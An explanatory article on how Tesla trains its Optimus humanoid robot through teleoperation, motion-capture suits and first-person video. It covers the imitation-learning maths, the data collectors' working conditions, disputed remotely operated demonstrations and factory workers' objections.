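# How Tesla trains its Optimus robot: remote control, motion capture and learning from video

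## What Optimus is and how a robot learns from people

Optimus is a humanoid robot that Tesla, the American electric-car maker, has been developing since 2021. It walks on two legs and weighs about 70 kilograms, and Tesla wants its hands to be as dexterous as human ones. The company announced it for factory tasks that were "unsafe, repetitive, or boring" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2024, *Tesla is hiring workers for $48 an hour to wear motion-capture suits*). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has since described a much larger market for the robot, doing household chores and looking after children and elderly parents. Tesla showed the first prototypes in 2022 and a second generation in December 2023.

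The third generation of Optimus is the one Tesla plans to build in volume. At its factory in Fremont, California, the company replaced the production lines for two older car models with one for Optimus. Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that "early production" had started there by October 2026, citing what Musk told investors on 21 October. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that the first outside buyers should be companies with industrial jobs that are dangerous, are repetitive or run around the clock.

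### Why Tesla trains the robot instead of programming each task

A conventional factory robot repeats a path that an engineer has programmed. This works because the factory is set up for the robot, so parts arrive in the same place every time and people stay out of the way. A kitchen isn't set up like this, so a program for wiping the table would need to find the table's edges, tell a stain from the grain of the wood, handle a cloth that folds differently each time, press hard enough but not too hard, and deal with a cup in the middle. Each of these tasks needs its own rules, the rules need exceptions, and very little of the work carries over to loading a dishwasher.

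PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026) says that writing a program for every possible task is therefore not feasible. On Tesla's second-quarter earnings call on 22 July 2026, Musk described the goal as a robot that can do a task "without any programming" once somebody asks for it or shows the robot a video. He added that nobody had achieved this yet. With this approach, engineers still write the training software and decide which recordings to use, but adding a new task becomes mostly a matter of collecting examples.

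### From a recording to a trained behaviour

A neural network called the policy learns from those examples to turn what the robot senses into movement commands. In imitation learning, engineers train the policy to reproduce what a demonstrator did in the same situation.

In the table-wiping example, a person steers the robot by remote control. The numbers here are illustrative, not Tesla's. Thirty times a second, a computer stores a pair made up of an observation o and an action a. The observation holds the camera images and the current angles of the robot's joints. The action, also called the action label, is the command the operator sent at that moment. One 20-second wipe gives 600 pairs, so 500 wipes, on different tables with different cloths and spills, give 300,000. Someone then throws out the attempts that went badly.

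The policy contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together go by the symbol θ. Training means choosing θ so as to

minimise Σ ‖π_θ(o) − a‖²

where π_θ(o) is the command that the policy gives for observation o, and the sum runs over all the recorded pairs. The double bars stand for the size of the difference between the policy's command and the demonstrator's. If the operator's command for two joints was 40 and 10 degrees, and the policy gives 43 and 6, the pair adds 3² + 4² = 25 to the total. The training software works out which small change in θ would reduce the total for a batch of pairs, makes that change and goes on to the next batch, many thousands of times over.

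Engineers then load the policy onto the robot. The cameras send the policy an observation, the policy returns a command, the arm moves, and the cycle repeats. Engineers write no code specifically for stains. Whether the robot can wipe a table it has never seen depends largely on how varied the recordings were.

The formula can fail when people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators moved the cloth around the cup to the left and half to the right, the command with the smallest total squared error would be the average of the two, which would push the cloth straight into the cup. Many robotics researchers therefore train policies to pick one of several plausible movements instead of averaging them.

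Small errors also compound, so a policy that looks nearly perfect when engineers check it one frame at a time can still fail at most of its tasks. If wiping the table takes 100 independent steps, the policy gets each one right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the job, then the chance of finishing is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. That chance rises to about 90% if the policy is right 99.9% of the time at each step, and to about 99% if it is right 99.99% of the time.

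In practice, the steps depend on one another. Many mistakes are harmless, because the robot can wipe a missed streak on the next pass. Others make further mistakes more likely. During training, every observation came from a demonstrator's run, but when the robot works on its own, each observation depends on what the policy just did. If the hand drifts two centimetres too high, the cloth leaves the table and the cameras show a scene that no demonstrator produced. The policy has no example of that scene to follow, so its next command is more likely to be wrong too. One remedy is to record recoveries on purpose. The operator starts from a bad position, or takes over when the policy goes wrong, and the correction is added to the training data.

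### What each kind of data records

Imitation learning requires pairs of observations and actions. The three sources of human data that matter for Optimus differ in how much of each pair they supply.

| Source | What it records | What it lacks | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation: a person controls the robot remotely and it follows their movements | The robot's own camera images and joint readings, with the command for each moment | Much of the operator's sense of touch | A working robot and an operator for every hour of data |
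| Motion capture: a sensor suit tracks a person's body | The positions of human joints over time | The robot's commands, and the force of each contact | Suits and paid wearers, but no robot |
| Plain video | Images of a person at work | Action labels, forces, and whatever the camera could not see | Cameras and computing, and little else when the footage already exists |

Teleoperation data can go into the formula almost as it stands. Motion-capture data cannot, because a record of a human elbow is not a command for a robot's elbow. The step between them is retargeting, which converts a human movement into one that the robot's differently built body can make. A common way to do it is to look, at each moment, for the robot joint angles q that

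minimise Σ ‖f_k(q) − p_k‖²

without going beyond what the joints allow. Here p_k is the position of a point on the person's body, such as the wrist or a fingertip, scaled to the robot's size, and f_k(q) is the place where the robot's matching point would end up. The choice of points matters. If a robot with shorter arms simply copied the angles of a person's shoulder and elbow, the cloth would stop short of the far side of the table. Matching the position of the hand gets the cloth there, though with the elbow somewhere else. Even then the suit has not measured how hard the person pressed, and a reach that is comfortable for a human may tip the robot over.

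Video, which Tesla made its main data source in mid-2025, leaves even more to work out. Software can estimate the positions of the hands and joints in each frame and then retarget them as it would data from a suit, but the estimates get worse when the cloth hides the fingers. Another method is to train a second network on robot recordings with action labels until it can guess which command leads from one image to the next, and then use it to label the video.

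Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president of AI, told investors on the company's July call that Optimus can learn from watching Tesla's factory workers and from internet footage of people doing tasks at work and at home. He said a dedicated team then supplies a "relatively small amount" of very high-quality demonstrations for post-training, which refines a network that has already learned from the bulk of the data. Elluswamy did not explain the hard part, which is how Tesla gets action labels for the footage.

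All human data is to some degree imperfect for training a robot, because the robot's body differs from a person's. This difference is called the embodiment gap, and Optimus has a humanoid shape partly to narrow it. Elluswamy said that human form and function let Optimus learn from people across a wide variety of tasks, and expected the robots' own practice to close any remaining "minor form factor gaps".

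"Minor" probably understates the gap for the hands. Lambert reports that on the October call, a Tesla engineer called the hand one of the hardest pieces of hardware and said its design was still changing. Musk explained that the fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant wear, though they can't heal as human skin does. Wiping, gripping and folding all depend on finger contact, so the gap is likely to be widest in the tasks that make up most of a household or factory robot's work. Changes to the hand also make old robot recordings less useful, because the commands in them were for a different machine, while footage of people doesn't become outdated in this way.

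Collecting the data is also expensive. Animesh Garg, a robotics professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who also worked at Nvidia, told Business Insider in 2024 that the data collection Tesla needed "would easily be half-a-billion dollars", with no guarantee of success, in remarks that Rogelberg quotes. The estimate came without a breakdown. Half a billion dollars would pay for roughly ten million hours of work at $48 an hour, the top rate Tesla was then advertising for the workers who produce this data, not counting the cost of building or repairing robots. Tesla's cars send back driving data while their owners drive them, but Tesla has no comparable fleet of Optimus robots.

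So the cheapest data is the least complete, and the best data can be recorded only while a robot is in use. Tesla's plans suggest that footage of people will not be enough by itself. Musk said in October that "we actually need to make a lot of Optimi" to get the training data (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*).

### What Tesla has made public

Outsiders know about these methods largely from what Tesla tells its investors. The quarterly updates it files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission are short and fairly careful. Earnings calls go into more detail, but the speakers have a reason to support the share price, and they mix what the company does now with what it hopes to do. In 2022 Musk suggested that production of Optimus could begin as early as 2023, but it began three years after that. Elluswamy's statement that Tesla collects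 data from its factory workers describes current practice, so it deserves more trust than the forecasts of what the robot will learn from them.

Press reports of the calls add further errors. PYMNTS wrote on 23 July 2026 that Optimus had moved into production that quarter. The day before, Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) had listed the Fremont line as under construction, and Musk had said on the call that production would start soon. The PYMNTS article also attributes a remark about suppliers to "Karen Cattan", while a transcript of the call attributes it to Karn Budhiraj.

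Job advertisements are useful because Tesla writes them to fill posts, not to impress investors. They describe what data collectors wear and do all day, but not what engineers later do with the recordings. Tesla's videos show people and robots working together, but the company chooses which takes to show, and viewers cannot tell how many attempts failed. Workers' accounts give a closer view of daily practice but are usually anonymous. In October 2026 Business Insider, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that trainers at Fremont wore helmets with cameras to record tasks for Optimus. Stanciuc, who relayed the report for The Next Web, noted that the outlet had not verified it.

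A technical paper would give outsiders firmer evidence, since robotics papers normally report how much data was used and how often the robot succeeded. It is unclear whether Tesla has published one on Optimus training. Elluswamy gave a detailed answer in July, but he cited no paper and did not say how many hours had been recorded or how often the robot succeeded at any task.

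## Motion-capture suits, VR headsets and remote control, 2022 to 2025

Tesla relied on motion-capture suits and teleoperation to train Optimus until about June 2025, when it began moving to cameras alone, according to eWeek's *Why Tesla's Robot Optimus Has a New Training Strategy*. A suit can record how a person moves with no robot present, or it can steer a robot in real time. Tesla used suits to record people before it used them to steer robots, and the two methods produce quite different recordings.

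### From recorded poses to robots under remote control

At AI Day in 2022, Tesla said it used motion capture to record key frames, which are selected poses from a person's movement. An optimisation program then adjusted the poses so that the robot could grasp an object and keep its balance, as Robotics 24/7 reported in *Tesla Shares More Details About Optimus Humanoid Robot* (2022). A few poses can outline one movement, but they are far too little data to train a policy by imitation.

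At the 2023 shareholders' meeting, Musk showed a video of a more ambitious use of the suits. Operators in tracking suits and head-mounted cameras did simple tasks by hand while a virtual model of Optimus copied them. New Atlas' *Tesla's Optimus robot is learning to navigate, sense and pick things up* contrasts this with the method of Sanctuary AI, another robotics company, whose operators steered a real robot and could see and feel only what it sensed. The article expects Sanctuary's data to be better, because Tesla's recordings captured how a person picks something up but included no data from the robot itself.

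By the winter of 2023–24, Tesla was also controlling real robots remotely. Electrek's *Tesla releases new Optimus humanoid robot video that creates controversy* states, without citing a source, that operators controlled everything the second-generation robot did in its December 2023 launch video. In January 2024, Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt, and viewers spotted an operator's glove at the edge of the frame (New Atlas' *Busted*). Musk then wrote that Optimus "cannot yet do this autonomously", but that one day it would not need "a fixed table with a box that has only one shirt" (IoT World Today's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Optimus Folds Laundry in New Video*).

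Rogelberg describes a Tesla video from May 2024 in which dozens of workers in suits and headsets stand beside the robots and slowly mime lifting and placing things. The robots make the same movements with real objects in front of them. The video also shows Optimus sorting battery cells, and Tesla engineer Julian Ibarz said this "autonomous behavior" could run for hours until the robot needed charging, according to *Tesla bot shown working at a factory* (2024).

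### How the teleoperation loop works

Tesla's videos show the equipment and the robots, but not the software that connects them, so most of what follows comes from research on other robots.

The operator first has to see the cell. In *Learning Panorama-Aware VLA for Mobile Manipulation with Whole-Body Teleoperation* (2026), the operator can either watch the robot directly from nearby or work from elsewhere, wearing a headset that shows live video from the robot's cameras. Tesla's workers wore headsets even when they stood next to the robots, so they were probably looking through the robots' cameras. If an operator can see a cell that is hidden from those cameras, the recorded images won't show the reason for the operator's movement, so the policy can't learn when to make it.

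Next, the suit and gloves measure how the operator reaches for the cell. Many research suits use inertial sensors, which measure rotation and acceleration. *Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation of a Humanoid Robot Using IMU-Based Motion Capture* (2026) lists noise in these measurements as one of the main difficulties of steering a humanoid this way. Some research systems use handheld controllers and a few body trackers instead of a suit, but a controller that only opens and closes a gripper can't record what each finger does. Tesla's equipment included gloves, which suggests the company wanted to record finger movements as well.

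Software then retargets the measurements to the robot's body, fast enough to keep up with the operator. *Teleopit* (2026) divides this work into three parts: converting the operator's body movements into ones the robot can physically carry out, mapping the operator's fingers to the robot's hand, and turning the robot's view when the operator's head turns. Tesla has to solve the same problems but may do so differently.

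The robot moves, its cameras send back new images, and the operator corrects the reach. Each step adds delay. If the delay around the whole loop is a tenth of a second and the robot's hand is moving at half a metre per second, the hand is five centimetres ahead of where it appears in the headset. Operators cope by slowing down, which may be why Tesla's workers moved slowly in the video. A policy that learns from slow demonstrations tends to be slow too.

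Touch is harder to send back to the operator than images. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes unilateral systems, in which any touch signal is only a cue, from bilateral ones, which couple the person and the robot directly so the operator can feel the robot's contact with an object. A Tesla clip from 2023 shows an operator wearing haptic gloves, which produce sensations of touch, but the robot was virtual. It is unknown whether the gloves later passed on what a real Optimus hand was touching. Without touch feedback, the operator has to judge by eye whether the fingers have a firm grip.

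Finally, a computer stores the images, joint readings and command for each moment. Storing the command as well as the hand's actual position preserves some information about force. When the fingers close on the cell, the commanded position may be two millimetres past the cell's surface, and the motors press harder because the fingers can't reach it.

Tesla did train on this kind of data. Milan Kovac, then head of Optimus engineering, referred to "teleoperated bot data" in *Having Optimus learn straight from internet videos* (2025) and called it "heavier operationally" than learning from video.

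### The data collectors

Tesla hired people to do this work full-time. A February 2024 advertisement for a "Data Collection Operator" offered $16 to $40 an hour and listed experience with VR equipment as a plus. By August the range was $25.25 to $48, and the job involved wearing a headset as well as a suit, as Business Insider reported in *Tesla is paying up to $48 per hour* (2024).

Applicants had to be between 5 feet 7 inches and 5 feet 11 inches tall and able to walk for more than seven hours a day. Stephen (2024) adds in *Tesla Leverages VR for Robotics Development* that they had to carry up to 30 pounds of equipment. The job included walking a set test route, performing assigned movements, starting and stopping the recording devices, and uploading the data with a daily report. Three shifts let Tesla use its equipment around the clock.

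According to the advertisement, applicants also had to tolerate disorientation and "VR sickness symptoms". *Telexistence and Teleoperation for Walking Humanoid Robots* (2018) describes how operators can become nauseous when they have to adapt to a robot that walks at a different speed from them, because what they see doesn't match what they feel. Delays in the video may also make the robot harder to control.

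Tesla's stated reason for the height limits was the suits. Christian Hubicki, a roboticist at Florida A&M University, told Business Insider that Tesla probably also wanted people close to the robot's own size, which Musk had put at about 5 feet 8 inches. *Moving Through Clutter* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, expresses the mismatch as a scale factor:

α = h_r / h_o

where h_r is the robot's height and h_o the operator's. For Optimus, α is 68/67, or about 1.01, with the shortest operator Tesla would accept, and 68/71, or 0.96, with the tallest. Someone 6 feet 4 inches tall would bring it down to 0.89. If software shrinks that person's movements to fit the robot, a reach of 70 centimetres becomes 63, but the battery tray stays where it is and the robot's hand stops seven centimetres short. During teleoperation, the operator can see this and reach further. Nobody makes that correction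 in a suit-only recording, so height probably matters more there. *Moving Through Clutter* gets round the problem by enlarging or shrinking a virtual room to suit the operator, which isn't possible in a real factory.

Even a person of the right height may have longer legs or shorter arms than the robot. *Retargeting Matters* (2025) found that scaling caused most of the faults in the other retargeting methods it examined, so its own method uses separate scaling factors for different parts of the body. Tesla's height limits reduce this mismatch but don't eliminate it. Tesla later loosened them slightly. Its listing for a *Data Collection Operator, Optimus* sets the maximum height at 6 feet and still requires the suit and headset.

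Business Insider reviewed LinkedIn profiles and found that more than 50 people had worked as data collectors at some point in the year to August 2024. The count leaves out anyone without a profile, and it doesn't show how many worked at the same time. Jonathan Aitken, a robotics expert at the University of Sheffield, said Tesla was among the first to try the method at this scale and for such varied tasks.

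Tesla's data collection was still small compared with what outside experts thought the company needed. Garg, the robotics professor who put the cost at half a billion dollars, estimated that Optimus would need hundreds of thousands to millions of hours of data to learn to work in Tesla's factories. If 50 people each recorded seven hours a day for 250 days a year, they would produce 87,500 hours annually. At that rate, a million hours would take more than 11 years, assuming they recorded for the whole shift and every recording was usable. Garg's range is a rough guess, but even its lower end would have taken a team of this size more than two years.

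### What workers said about the robot's abilities

In November 2025 Business Insider published interviews with five current and former workers, whose accounts were less flattering than Tesla's videos. Workers described motion sickness from the equipment and a button that tested whether Optimus could do a task alone. Three people said that Optimus usually could not.

The workers' account is useful evidence because Tesla didn't stage these attempts for an audience, but it isn't a success rate. Engineers test a policy partly to find out where it fails, so a robot in training will fail more often than one doing a task it has mastered. The account is compatible with Ibarz's claim that Optimus could sort batteries for hours, if sorting batteries was one of the few tasks it had learned well.

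Optimus also fell over when it bent or leaned, according to the interviews. A person who bends to pick something up pushes their hips back to keep their weight above their feet. The robot's weight is distributed differently, so the same pose can tip it forward. Retargeting software that matches only the positions of the hands and feet won't prevent this, so the robot needs a separate balance controller that can override the operator's movement.

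Business Insider also reported that Tesla kept teleoperation mostly for investor visits. In a May 2025 post, Kovac treated it as a way to collect training data, so the workers may have been describing the period after Tesla switched to video. If they were right, the robots shown to investors were the most likely to be controlled by a person.

### Remote control in public demonstrations

An audience can't easily tell whether a robot is under remote control or running its own policy. This was already a problem with the first prototype. IEEE Spectrum's *For Better or Worse, Tesla Bot Is Exactly What We Expected* (2022) criticized Tesla's clips of it carrying a box and holding a watering can for leaving viewers with "no idea" whether it was autonomous or how many attempts it had needed.

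The confusion was greatest at Tesla's "We, Robot" event near Los Angeles on 10 October 2024, where the company presented its robotaxi. Optimus robots poured drinks, talked to guests and played rock, paper, scissors. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024) cited people familiar with the matter, who said that employees elsewhere oversaw many of these interactions, though the robots walked without outside control. One of these people said Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, too late to get the software ready.

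Musk didn't mention the operators on the webcast. Quartz reports that only some guests learned about them during the event. The YouTuber Marques Brownlee wrote that the people showing him around had "refused to say". Six days later Kovac acknowledged that the robots were "human assisted to some extent" (Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024)).

The event showed that about 20 robots could move among a crowd and handle drinks while people made many of the decisions. Kovac counted only one fall. The event revealed very little about what the policy could do, because guests had no way of finding out whether Optimus could pour a drink without human help. The claim that the robots walked autonomously also rests on anonymous sources.

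Tesla responded with a video of Optimus walking around one of its buildings, carrying a tray of batteries and handing out drinks. The captions that Axios quotes say the robot could explore unfamiliar spaces "autonomously", but they don't apply that word to lifting things. Cuts in a video can also hide failures. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, said of one Optimus video that almost every shot lasted two or three seconds, and that when no single shot shows a whole task, the robot usually isn't doing it well (NYU Tandon's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*).

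The next dispute began in December 2025 at "Autonomy Visualized", a Tesla event in Miami, when an Optimus handing out water knocked over some bottles, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that some viewers thought the gesture looked like a person taking off a VR headset. Tesla didn't respond to questions from Fortune or Popular Science.

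Remote control would explain the gesture well, because an operator who took off the headset while the suit was still connected would make the robot raise its hands in just this way. A less likely explanation is that Tesla trained a policy on recordings that continued until the operators removed their headsets, and the policy learned the gesture from them. The video doesn't show which explanation is correct or why the robot lost its balance.

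Musk has said that nobody was controlling Optimus in other demonstrations. In October 2025 he described a video of it practising martial arts as "AI, not tele-operated". That month he also told investors that "nobody was controlling it" when it performed kung fu beside the actor Jared Leto at a film premiere. Quiroz-Gutierrez's report includes no independent confirmation of either statement.

Even if both are true, they show less than they may seem to. A robot can perform a kung fu routine without an operator by following a stored sequence of human movements while a trained controller keeps it upright. Balancing through fast kicks and turns is difficult, but the robot doesn't have to recognise an object, choose what to do with it or recover when it slips, as it would when handing a stranger a bottle of water.

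## Filming people instead, from 2025

In May 2025 Tesla released a video of Optimus doing household and factory tasks. Quartz reports that the robot put rubbish in a bin, tore a paper towel off a roll, vacuumed, stirred a pot and did some simple assembly. Tesla said that a single neural network had learned all these tasks from videos of people, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Shows Off New Optimus Robot Skills Learned from Human Videos* (2025).

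### Kovac's announcement and the change in June

Kovac, who still ran Optimus engineering, wrote on 21 May that the team could now transfer "a big chunk of the learning" from human videos to the robots, but so far only from first-person videos. These show a task from roughly where the person's eyes are. Learning from internet videos, which often show a person from across the room, was still a goal.

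First-person video is the easier case for transfer, because the robot's own cameras see its hands from a similar angle. The Tesla North article treats it as the harder case, saying the transfer works "even if" the video is first-person. Kovac claimed only that new tasks came together much faster than with teleoperated data "alone", which suggests that the team was still using some teleoperated data, but the article says Optimus can learn new actions without hands-on data collection.

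On 6 June Kovac announced that he was leaving the job. He said he needed more time with his family abroad and that this was "the only reason" (Mathews, 2025, *Departure of Tesla's humanoid robot boss caps tough week for Elon Musk*). Bloomberg reported that Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's driver-assistance software, would take over. Later that month Tesla told its data collectors that it was moving from motion-capture suits and teleoperation to collecting data with only cameras.

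Tesla told the workers it made the change because it could scale up data collection faster without the suits. This is plausible, because a person with a camera rig doesn't need a robot and can record anywhere. Tesla also expected to need a great deal of data. eWeek quotes Musk as saying in January 2025 that Optimus's training needs would ultimately be at least ten times those of the car.

The change seems to have begun under Kovac, who was already describing human video as the way forward two weeks before he left. Elluswamy probably sped it up, since Tesla's driving software also learns from camera images.

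### What the data collectors wear and do

Five current and former workers described the new routine in Business Insider's *Inside the glass-walled Tesla lab where workers train the Optimus robot*. Each collector wears a helmet and a backpack, which together hold five cameras pointing in all directions. The backpack weighs 30 to 40 pounds (14 to 18 kilograms). After June, Tesla also placed fixed cameras around the workers. Jonathan Aitken, the Sheffield roboticist, said these could add a broader view of the surroundings.

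Some workers also wear what they call haptic gloves, which track small hand movements. The gloves can keep recording when the fingers are hidden from the cameras.

Most new collectors wipe a table, sometimes for weeks. They take a step, wipe, go back to a "reset pose" and start again, hundreds of times in an eight-hour shift. The pose presumably helps software find where one example ends and the next begins. Other collectors lift cups, open curtains or put shapes into the slots of a baby's puzzle. A thick manual explains how to do each task, a partner checks that the collector follows it, and reviewers comment on the collector's body angle. One worker said that reviewers criticised movements that didn't look "human enough".

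In other sessions, a headset shows the collector a series of AI-generated prompts and allows three to five seconds for each. Workers said they had to squat, sprint, act like a gorilla, pretend to play golf and do the "Chicken Dance". Two recalled prompts that made them uncomfortable, such as crawling on all fours or taking off a piece of clothing. Aitken suggested that seemingly random tasks could show Tesla which areas it still needed to cover. A mimed golf swing adds an unusual posture to the data, although it contains no information about how to grip a club. A robot trained only on footage of people wiping tables may have trouble with such postures.

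The work is hard on the body. One former worker blamed the unbalanced backpack for a back injury and a loss of feeling in the right leg, and went on medical leave. Others said they had seen colleagues hurt their backs and necks. Tesla expects collectors to produce at least four hours of usable video per shift and can penalise those who fall short. It now has them test less often whether the robot can do the task, so they have less idea whether their footage is useful.

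More than 100 people worked on data collection at one point, but Tesla cut dozens of them in September 2025 after performance reviews. As an illustration of what a team of this size could produce, 100 collectors who each met the four-hour minimum would record

100 × 4 = 400 hours a day

and, over 250 working days,

400 × 250 = 100,000 hours a year.

Even the low end of Garg's estimate, hundreds of thousands of hours, would take such a team years. Each person can film for only so many hours a day, so Tesla can go far beyond 100,000 hours only if many more people wear cameras or if it uses footage it doesn't have to film. The total number of hours also doesn't measure variety, and a policy probably learns more from a hundred hours at many different tables than from a thousand hours at one.

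### How a robot can learn from footage of people

The steps below are ones that robotics researchers commonly use, and Tesla's own may differ. Suppose a collector picks up a cup.

Software first has to find the hand in three dimensions. A single image leaves this open, because a small hand near the camera looks the same as a large hand further away. If two cameras side by side see the same fingertip, its distance Z is

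Z = f × B / d

where B is the distance between the cameras, f is their focal length in pixels, and d is how far the fingertip shifts between the two images, also in pixels. With cameras 20 centimetres apart and a focal length of 600 pixels, a shift of 240 pixels puts the fingertip 50 centimetres away. An error of one pixel changes the answer by about two millimetres. For a fingertip three metres away, the same error changes it by nearly eight centimetres. Cameras on the collector's own body are therefore well placed to record fingers. Christian Hubicki, the Florida A&M roboticist, thought that Tesla's several camera angles probably captured details such as the positions of joints and fingers, eWeek reports. Most internet videos come from one camera, which is part of what makes them harder to use.

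The helmet moves as well. If the collector looks up while reaching, the hand slides down the image even if it is holding still. Software can correct for this with

P = R p + t

where p is the hand's position relative to the helmet, R is the direction the helmet is facing, t is the helmet's position in the room, and P is the hand's position in the room. To find R and t, the software can follow fixed features such as the corners of a table or a door frame. This fits the workers' explanation that the cameras helped to place them precisely in their surroundings.

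Video of a person has no action labels, but the hand's path over the next moment can serve as one. For an image of a cup, for example, the action might be to move the hand twelve centimetres forward and close the fingers. After retargeting these movements to the robot, engineers can pretrain the policy on many such examples and then adjust it with robot data.

Some methods learn from video without tracking the hand. *GR00T N1* (2025), a paper on the chip company Nvidia's model for humanoid robots, uses a "latent-action codebook", a limited list of codes for changes between images. One network compares two images taken a moment apart and assigns a code to the difference, and a second tries to reconstruct the later image from the earlier one and the code. The codes have no preset meanings, but during training one may come to represent "the hand moves left", whether the hand is human or robotic.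 Robot recordings can then link that code to motor commands. Nvidia also trained a network to estimate actions from video, and it used both techniques to treat human footage as if it came from another kind of robot.

Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) tests how much such footage helps. The company, which develops software for robots, took models already trained on narrower or more varied robot data and trained them further on human and robot data together, using the same objective for both. It then tested them in situations that appeared only in the human videos. Human video nearly doubled the performance of the models with the most varied robot training but made little difference to those with narrow training. The company's explanation is that a model trained on many robots, tasks and places begins to represent human and robot hands in similar ways.

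1X, which makes a humanoid robot called NEO, started instead with a video-generating model of 14 billion parameters and trained it further on 900 hours of first-person human video. The model had then learned in general how people handle objects but was poor at generating videos of NEO doing the same, so 1X adapted it to the robot. In use, the model receives a written instruction and a starting image, and generates a video of NEO carrying out the task. A second network works out which movements would produce that video, and the robot makes them. Tesla's hypothetical 100 collectors, filming a total of 400 hours a day, would record 900 hours in less than three days, so Tesla would not be short of human footage for a method like this one.

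In *Project Go-Big*, a third company, Figure, trained a humanoid to follow spoken instructions for moving around, using only human video and no robot data. But the network only had to output how fast the robot should move across the floor and turn. These commands apply in much the same way to a person and a robot, and other software can control the legs. Picking up a cup depends far more on the shape and strength of the hand.

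### The missing sense of touch

Robert Griffin, a senior research scientist at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, objected to the change when it became public. According to eWeek, he argued that teleoperation lets the robot learn by physically interacting with its surroundings, and that without this it is much harder for the AI to apply what it sees in a video to the real world. Molla, in *Tesla's robots get the same treatment as its cars*, also describes video as less robust, though cheaper and easier to scale.

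A full carton and an empty one look the same in a video until someone lifts them. The person lifting the full one feels its weight immediately and tightens their grip. The video shows the carton going up, but not how hard the fingers squeezed or what the person felt that made them squeeze harder. Pushing an electrical connector into its socket is even harder to capture on video, because what matters is a few millimetres of movement against rising resistance, usually hidden behind the worker's fingers.

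Supporters of video say its advantages make up for this. *HumanEgo Zero-Shot Robot Learning from Minutes of Human Egocentric Videos* argues that anyone can record first-person video anywhere, without a robot or a special workspace. It even calls such video a better source than robot data, because it shows people dealing with the world that robots will have to work in. Video also contains some indirect evidence of force, such as a sponge flattening or a bag sagging. A company can add robot data to cover what video lacks, as Elluswamy said Tesla does at the end of training.

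The outside experiments support only part of this answer. Human video can clearly teach a robot something, even about situations its own data never covered. But in Physical Intelligence's test, the benefit depended on a broad base of robot data, which a small amount added at the end does not provide. Tesla has teleoperation recordings from before June 2025, but they came from robots with older hands, and nobody outside the company knows how many there are or how varied they are. Griffin's objection is therefore strongest for factory work, where many tasks involve pressing one part into another.

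### Recording in the factories

Tesla employs many people who do such tasks all day. At its car plant in Fremont, collectors wearing the camera equipment have sorted vehicle parts and worked on conveyor belts. In January 2026, TechSpot, citing Business Insider, reported that training there had been going on for more than a year and that the collectors usually worked away from the production lines to avoid disrupting them. Because Tesla switched from suits to cameras in June 2025, the earliest of that work probably involved suits. Tesla had also tested a lighter version of the camera rig that fits in a waist pack.

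Managers at the factory in Austin, Texas, told staff at a meeting that large-scale data collection would start there in February 2026. Filming in a working factory lets Tesla record the parts, lighting and clutter that Optimus would have to deal with, which a laboratory can only imitate.

In Germany, the plan raised a labour law problem before any filming was known to have begun. According to an internal memo reported by the newspaper Handelsblatt and summarised in it-daily's *Tesla Trains Optimus to Work Like a Human at German Factory*, Tesla wants selected workers at its Grünheide plant near Berlin to wear backpack-mounted cameras and record themselves picking up tools, moving components and carrying out whole sequences of work. German works councils, which represent a company's employees, usually have a say over any system that could monitor staff, and Tesla had not yet discussed the project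 with the one at Grünheide. It was also unclear whether workers could refuse or would get extra pay. The request came while the union IG Metall was asking the courts to annul the plant's works council elections, as mind HR's *Germany* reports.

Tesla was also still expanding in Fremont. In late October 2026 it advertised three full-time jobs there, for a data collection coordinator, a data collection supervisor and a second supervisor for the night shift. *特斯拉Optimus招数据岗确认* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, takes the night job as a sign that Tesla wants to collect data around the clock. Tesla had already advertised three shifts in 2024, so night work wasn't new, but a night supervisor suggests a team large enough to need one. The article also says that operators must wear motion-capture suits and VR headsets to collect such data, but this is the writer's commentary and does not come from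 the advertisements.

### Workers' objections and the return of sensor suits

A dispute with factory workers is better evidence that Tesla still used suits. In January 2026, managers asked workers at plants in Texas and California to wear suits with motion sensors while they did their normal jobs, according to the Italian broadcaster Sky TG24's *Protesta dei lavoratori Tesla contro l'addestramento dei robot Optimus* (2026), which cites the American technology publication The Information. Many workers saw that they would be training the machines meant to replace them. In response to their discontent, Tesla hired people specifically to record data, installed cameras in the plants, and moved most of the recording away from the active lines.

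il Giornale's *Tesla allena i robot con gli operai, sale la rivolta* (2026), published a day later, goes further. It says that the workers refused to have anything to do with the project and that Tesla had to slow the training down and look for trainers outside the company. The two articles are probably not independent. Il Giornale quotes an unnamed report, and both may go back to The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. Sky TG24 names its source and makes the more modest claim, so its version is the safer one: workers complained, and Tesla stopped relying on them to wear the suits.

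The change of course was also only partly new. Tesla had employed dedicated data collectors since 2024, and those at Fremont were already working in separate areas. In January, Tesla first tried to recruit ordinary production workers, who would have provided far more hours than a team of 100 and would have been doing real work instead of acting it out. Sky TG24 reports that by September, collectors in the separate areas were simulating assembly and sorting. Simulated work is easier to film and repeat, but it leaves out many of the jams, dropped screws and badly fitting parts that a robot on a real line would have to cope with. The newly installed cameras could capture some of these, though from further away.

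The same collectors wore sensor suits and gloves along with camera helmets. Sky TG24 lists these items separately, so "suits" is unlikely to be a loose name for the camera rig. Workers at the engineering headquarters had also kept wearing motion-capture suits after June 2025 when they controlled robots for visiting investors. The change to cameras was therefore never complete, and Molla's statement that Tesla moved to "mostly" video fits the evidence better than the "only cameras" that workers heard about in June.

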